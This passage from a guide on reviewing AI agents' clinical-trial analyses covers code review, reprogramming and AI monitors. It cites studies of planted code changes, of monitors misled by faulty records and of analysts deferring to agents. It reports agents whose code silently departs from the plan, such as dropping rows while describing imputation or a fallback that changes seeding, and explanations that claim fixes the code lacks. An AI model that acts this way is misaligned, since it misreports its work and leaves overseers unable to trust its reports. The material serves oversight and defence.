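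Five analysts who had used the system estimated that it cut their active work on a typical study by a median of 37.5%. They assumed that physicians answered every question immediately, which would rarely happen in practice.

The 11 spoiled selections are a good reason to check more than the amended part. If an amendment changes only the missing-data rule, the list of eligible patients should be the same before and after. A statistician can compare the hashes of the two lists in seconds if the program writes both lists in the same order and format.

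## Reviewing a finished analysis for substitutions

Even if the patient list matches, the agent may not have fitted the required model to those patients, so someone has to review the finished analysis. An expert can compare the code with the plan line by line, a second analyst can repeat the work from the plan alone, or an AI monitor can look for departures from the plan.

| Review | Works from | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Main cost |
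|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-to-plan review | Plan, code and logs | Wrong variables, age limits and units | Faults buried in long code | Hours of an expert's time |
| Independent reprogramming | Plan and raw data | Any departure that changes the numbers | Mistakes that both analysts make | A second analysis |
| AI monitor | Whatever files it receives | Suspicious places in a large body of code | What a change means, quite often | Checking its false alarms |

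### Comparing the code with the plan

Reading the formula from the fitted model is safer than reading it from the script. In R, a full stop at the end of a formula stands for every other column in the data. If the number of injections is one of those columns, it enters the model even though its name never appears in the script. The list of coefficients in the output shows which variables the model included. The reviewer has to check that list for extra variables as well as missing ones.

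To check the population, the reviewer needs the number of patients left after each eligibility rule. Suppose the code leaves 940 patients after the age rule, but the statistician counts 955. The 15 missing patients may all be exactly at the age limit. Comparing only the final totals is riskier because two errors can cancel out.

Units matter most in thresholds. In one of the hospital-record questions, a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL (about 26.5 µmol/L) counted as kidney injury. If a hospital records creatinine in µmol/L and the code still uses 0.3, almost any rise will count as an injury.

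R's usual Cox routine prints the number of rows it used and the number it dropped, which can reveal a breach of the missing-data rule even when the code doesn't. If the agent selected 900 patients, with one row each, and the model used 862, then the model left out 38 patients, even if the report describes imputation. If the plan requires 20 imputed datasets, there should also be 20 fitted models.

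Splitting follow-up into intervals adds rows, but it shouldn't change the number of events or the total follow-up time. A patient followed for 24 months contributes 24 months whether their data take up one row or eight. If the total rises, some intervals probably overlap. In the eye run with too many rows, checking the total follow-up time would have helped to show whether the extra intervals overlapped or were only shorter.

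The reviewer should compare the plan with the code, not with the agent's description of the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, a hotline decides which calls to investigate, and the families it investigates receive services that make another call less likely. If similar children have a 30% risk of another call without services and a 10% risk with them, and half receive services, the records show a risk of 20%. A model trained on all the records will therefore underestimate the risk for children who receive no services. One remedy is to train only on the cases that were not investigated, provided that the recorded variables account for how the hotline chose which calls to investigate.

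The five newest models acknowledged this problem in the explanation but did not deal with it in the code in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Some responses openly described their predictions as risk under past decisions, but a reviewer who skimmed the explanation could easily assume that the code had fixed the problem.

Those prompts gave no guidance on method. When Zhang and Coston specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the code was right. The results were much better than in the eye test, where half of the completed runs with a written plan gave results that were far off. One likely reason is that Zhang and Coston asked for a single piece of code and put the key instruction in the prompt itself.

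### A second analysis from the plan alone

Standard practice for a trial's main results is to have a second analyst program the analysis independently. The second analyst receives the plan and the raw data but not the first analyst's code. The two then compare their patient lists, prepared datasets and estimates, and trace each difference to its cause.

Reviewers can use this method without suspecting a particular fault. An extra variable, a wrong inequality sign or a badly split follow-up can each change the numbers. The method can miss a substitution that doesn't change them, as probably happened in one guided Chat run.

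The guided eye runs give a rough idea of how well agents could check each other. The eight completed runs form 28 pairs. If hazard ratios within 0.01 of each other count as a match, 19 pairs disagree, six agree on roughly the right value, and three agree on a wrong value of about 1.26. Comparing patient counts would have caught two of those three pairs, because they include the run with 5,809 eyes. The third pair would have agreed on both the count and the wrong hazard ratio. A stricter tolerance would have separated that pair too, but it would also have flagged some accurate runs.

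Reprogramming an analysis takes about as much work as doing it a second time, so people tend to reserve it for the most important results. An agent could greatly reduce that work, but it may repeat mistakes from the first analysis.

### Why two agents can agree on the wrong answer

Suppose each of two agents makes a particular mistake in a share p of analyses, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The chance that both make it in the same analysis is

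p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that the second agent makes the mistake if the first has. The table assumes each agent makes the mistake 10% of the time.

| Correlation between the agents' mistakes | Share of the first agent's mistakes that the comparison misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

The unguided Chat and Code eye runs all made the same boundary error. A reviewer who compared any two of them would have found the same wrong set of eyes in both and taken the match as confirmation.

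Using agents from two companies may not help much. Without guidance, none of the six older models in Zhang and Coston's test dealt with the effect of past decisions in either the child-welfare or the healthcare task. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In healthcare, a second agent from either company would almost always have repeated the first agent's mistake.

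A human analyst is less likely to share an agent's habits but may accept the same software defaults, such as dropping incomplete rows. Using a different statistical package for the second analysis can reveal some of the problems these defaults cause. The second analyst should also work from the approved plan rather than the agent's restatement of it, since a requirement missing from the restatement would be missing from both analyses.

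### Planted changes that pass every test

An AI monitor can read far more code than a person can, but it has to recognise when code that runs normally departs from the required method. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* with SilentSwap, a benchmark built from 100 software tasks. Each task has a document that describes what a program should do, the program itself and a set of tests. The researchers used AI to make five small changes to each program, so that it did something plausible but different from what the document described. One changed program scored answers by similarity of meaning when the document required an exact match.

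Each program still passed its existing tests with all five changes in place. To confirm that each of the 500 changes altered the program's behaviour, the researchers used an extra test that only the original behaviour could pass. They ran it on the program with no changes, with only the change in question, with only the other four, and with all five. The test had to fail whenever the change was present and pass whenever it was absent. The monitors could not see these extra tests.

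None of the tasks was clinical, but an analysis script that runs without errors and departs from its plan poses a similar problem. The researchers scored eight models from 0 to 1 in several ways. The table shows two of these scores, one for explaining how the behaviour had changed, as judged by two other AI models, and one for pointing to the right lines of code.

| Monitor | Explaining the change: plain files | Explaining the change: graph | Finding the lines: plain files | Finding the lines: graph |
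|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The wide spread is partly due to the settings. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ranked highest, but they were also the only monitors that ran with reasoning, which was set to a low level. The other models might do considerably better with reasoning, and newer models probably would too.

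The "graph" columns show the results when the researchers organised the evidence first. Ordinary software, with no language model, splits the program into pieces and records where each came from. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a condition, an operation and a result, and links related behaviours. The monitor reads the parts that match the document, alongside the relevant passages and source code.

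On average, the graph raised the score for finding the lines from 0.41 to 0.56, but the score for explaining the change rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. This could still help a clinical review, because a statistician who knows which line to read can compare it with the plan. But an existing graph method, RepoGraph, lowered the explanation score for seven of the eight models.

Monitors did worse on longer inputs. For three of the models working from plain files, the average score for finding the lines fell from 0.56 in the shortest third of tasks to 0.43 in the longest third. The typical input was about 13,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in the shortest third and 32,000 in the longest. The graph raised the average score by about 0.12 in the longest third.

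In a related test on records of real coding sessions, these models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest cases and 42% of the longest, which typically had about 86,000 tokens. An analysis that takes hundreds of model turns can easily produce a longer log, so it may be better to give a monitor the plan and one stage of the analysis at a time.

### A fallback that changed the randomisation

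Sun and colleagues also built their graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one task, the program was supposed to give each problem its own random seed, the starting number a computer uses to generate random values. After a failure, a fallback ran the problems one after another and set the seeds differently. During the review, Codex found the change in the fallback code, told the user and restored the original seeding.

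Codex disclosed the main issue in all five tasks with the review procedure and in none without it. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the procedure, so the results don't show how often it would work on new cases.

In a clinical analysis, a fallback might change the random draws in a multiple imputation or a permutation test, which could move a p-value close to 0.05 across that threshold. A reviewer who reads only the main path through the code would miss the change, because the fallback runs only after a failure.

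### An AI audit of clinical prediction models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used clinical data and counted false alarms as well as detected flaws. They trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial, some to predict death within six months and others to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one added an abrupt step in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The flaws were large. For example, a patient in an affected subgroup whose predicted risk was 50% in the original model would have a predicted risk of 27% in the flawed copy.

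GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could request predictions for patients it made up, but it could not see the model's code. An audit typically took 16 minutes. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated the 72 audits as 24 independent cases, which gives a confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

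Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures described something present in the model but too small to pass, and many of those were probably harmless. Another 164, or 15% of the 1,089, matched nothing the researchers could find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in the clean models (17.3 per audit) than in the flawed ones (10.0), so a long list did not indicate a serious fault. The order of the list was more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But of the 21 clean-model audits that listed any problems, only six had a first problem that passed the check.

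Liu and Yang's script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is uneven because they designed the script knowing the three kinds of flaw, and it used the same measures as the check. The prompt had also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report. The result is still a good reason to use simple scripts wherever the plan makes clear what to look for, such as an excluded variable.

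This audit could not have shown whether a model followed a plan, because GPT-6 Astra judged the predictions against medical knowledge and had no plan to check them against. A survival model that wrongly included the injection count might still give sensible predictions. A monitor needs the plan to catch such an error, just as Waks and Glocker's AI judges needed the contract to notice a missing file.

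### Records that mislead a monitor

Extra information can also make a monitor worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four AI judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges received summaries of both standards and, in 24 cases, a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

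| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. In a clinical log, an entry such as "deviations: none declared" might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. A reviewer could run the monitor once without that entry.

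### Reviewers who go along with the agent

People often assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The study it summarises, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 analysts, who each used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

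The analysts made four methodological decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Both options in each decision were defensible. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

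Because neither option was wrong, this study measured deference rather than missed errors. A trial's plan settles most such choices in advance, so the finding matters most when the plan leaves a gap or the agent asks for approval of a deviation. In those cases, the statistician may well approve whatever the agent recommends and believe the decision was their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes as a weakness that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

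The same study also contains evidence in favour of agents. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI, compared with 6% with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI. It is unclear how comparable the two groups were, but the gap is too large to assume that working without an agent is safer.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests instructing the agent to state each choice and explain why the analyst might choose differently. This should help reviewers notice choices they would otherwise accept without thinking, but they would still have to read the code.

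Even a skilled reviewer may miss a substitution. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Reading mammograms is very different from reviewing code, but the result is a reason not to rely on a reviewer's seniority to catch substitutions.

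The look of a report can also influence reviewers. *DSArena* (2026) compared reports by 12 data-analysis agents and found that people tended to choose those with more figures and pages. AI judges gave more weight than people did to the number of tool calls and generated files. None of these features shows that an agent used the required method.

### When review time is short

A reviewer who has only an hour or two could work in this order, which starts with quick checks that would have caught the main errors in the eye study:

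1. Before opening the report, write down the variables, units and exclusions that the plan requires, and count the eligible patients independently.
2. Compare the numbers of patients and events and the total follow-up time with the agent's.
3. Read the formula from the fitted model and look for variables that should not be there.
4. Compare the number of patients selected with the number the model used, which shows whether it dropped incomplete records.
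5. Find every error, warning and retry in the log, and read the code that changed immediately afterwards, including any fallback.
6. Give an AI monitor the plan and the code, and check its most serious reports first.
7. Read the agent's summary last, so that its explanation doesn't influence the earlier checks.

Writing down the plan's requirements first may also help reviewers resist the agent's arguments, although many analysts in the farming study chose a side and later switched.

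If there is time for one larger check, a person should write new code from the plan and recompute the main result. This is worth doing for a trial that will determine a drug's approval or dose, even when the quicker checks find nothing, because it can expose a fault nobody thought to look for.
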